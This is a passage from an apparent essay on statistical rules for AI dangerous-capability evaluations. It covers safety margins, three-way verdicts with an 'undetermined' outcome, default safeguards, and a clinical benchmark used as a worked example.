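They also repeatedly resampled the measurements of 880 dimensions of real parts, each measured 32 times. Most verdicts never or almost never changed. But for 7.8% of the dimensions, over 20% of the resamples gave the less common verdict, and nearly all the instability was close to 1.33.

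A developer's models may stay near a threshold for longer than this suggests. Capabilities tend to rise from one model to the next, so some model will probably come close to each threshold, and that is when the verdict matters most.

One remedy is a safety margin. With 32 parts, an inspector who wants to approve a process at exactly 1.33 only 5% of the time should require an estimate of 1.62. In a second paper, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026), they show that several familiar rules have the same form:

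approve if estimate ≥ threshold + k × standard error.

A plain threshold has k = 0. A one-sided 95% confidence bound has k = 1.645, and so does a rule that requires a 95% posterior probability under a vague prior. A rule based on costs gives k = 1.645 if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and 2.33 if it is about 100 times as bad. The rules come from different schools of statistics, but they differ only in the size of the margin. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so a developer should use exact binomial cutoffs for 29 attempts at a 20% threshold.

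A margin changes the true success rate at which the verdict is about equally likely to go either way. The 5% test with "not crossed" as its null is stable for a model at 20%, which it flags only 4.9% of the time, but its verdict is about equally likely to go either way for a model at 33%. With "crossed" as the null, this happens at about 6%. The developer can choose which models get an unreliable verdict and can shrink the unreliable range by running more attempts, but there will always be some true rate at which the verdict could easily go either way.

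### A third verdict: undetermined

A developer can run both 5% tests and call the result "undetermined" if neither rejects its null. With 29 attempts, the developer would clear a model at 0 or 1 successes, flag it at 10 or more, and call 2 to 9 undetermined. Bayes factors can also give three verdicts. With flat curves and a bar of 3 in each direction, the developer would clear a model at 5 or fewer successes, flag it at 9 or more, and call 6 to 8 undetermined. The table gives the chance of each verdict.

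| True success rate | Two 5% tests: cleared | Undetermined | Flagged | Bayes factor bar of 3: cleared | Undetermined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 80% | Under 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 94% | 5% | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 64% | 36% | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| 50% | Under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

For a model exactly at the threshold, the two 5% tests usually return "undetermined" instead of a verdict as random as a coin toss, and two runs agree 88% of the time. One run very rarely clears a model that the other flags. At a true rate of 30%, this happens in 0.03% of pairs, compared with about 10% under the Bayesian rule. The Bayesian rule settles more cases because it accepts weaker evidence. It could instead require a Bayes factor of 3 to flag a model and 100 to clear it, which would leave 2 to 8 successes undetermined.

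The range of true rates for which "undetermined" is the most likely verdict shrinks slowly as the number of attempts grows. It runs from about 6% to 33% with 29 attempts, from 10% to 32% with 46, and from 17% to 23% with 460.

The model still has to be released with some set of safeguards, so the developer needs a default action for undetermined results, which reduces the three verdicts to two actions. If the developer restricts undetermined models, it restricts any model with 2 or more successes, including 80% of those with a true rate of 10%. If it leaves them unrestricted, it restricts only models with 10 or more successes, and misses 64% of those with a true rate of 30%. The developer therefore still has to choose where to put the burden of proof. The third verdict does let it report a lack of evidence as such, rather than as a finding that the model is safe or dangerous, and attach a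 plan for further tests.

The ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 were a default of this kind. Anthropic called them "provisional", which suggests that further evidence could change the decision. Outsiders can check a default more easily, though, if the developer also states which evidence would end it.

The default also affects how much testing the developer wants to do. If undetermined models are restricted, a small evaluation can't help the developer, because even 13 straight failures do not exclude a 20% success rate at the 5% level. If undetermined models are left unrestricted, the developer can more easily avoid a flag by running fewer attempts.

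### A three-way rule in use

A third verdict can cause problems, as a medical benchmark shows. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein decided that the best model would fail if its whole 95% Wilson interval was below 90% accuracy and pass if the whole interval was above. The third verdict, for an interval that crossed 90%, was to add more questions.

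In July 2026 the verdict was "fail". By October the best model was GPT-6 Astra Pro, with 127 of 137 answers correct and an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict became "undecided". Epstein had meanwhile raised the bar from 90% to 95%, after seeing earlier results, because he judged an error rate of one in ten too high for clinical use. With 137 questions, a model fails the 90% bar with 116 or fewer correct answers and passes with 131 or more. For the 95% bar, those limits are 125 and 136. GPT-6 Astra Pro is undecided under both bars, but a model with 118 correct answers, as Claude Opus 5.5 had, would go from undecided to fail.

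The verdict also depended on the answer key. Epstein found that one answer he had taken from a 2017 review no longer matched the Australian guideline. Correcting it raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's score from 126 to 127. If two of its correct answers turned out to be wrong, the model would fail. He estimates that, at its current accuracy, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%, up from about 205 before the correction.

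Epstein points out that the best of 28 models probably owes some of its score to luck, and that the rule doesn't correct for this. He also points out that the rule sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the interval each time he adds questions would increase the chance of a wrong verdict.

Before testing, a developer using a three-way rule for dangerous capabilities should therefore fix the two cutoffs, the size of any second round and the maximum number of attempts. If Sonnet 4 kept succeeding at its observed rate, a 5% test would flag it after roughly 95 attempts in total, which is feasible for an automated task. But a model with a true rate of 22% would need about 4,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of being flagged. For a model that close to the threshold, the default action may have to stay in place for as long as the model is in use.
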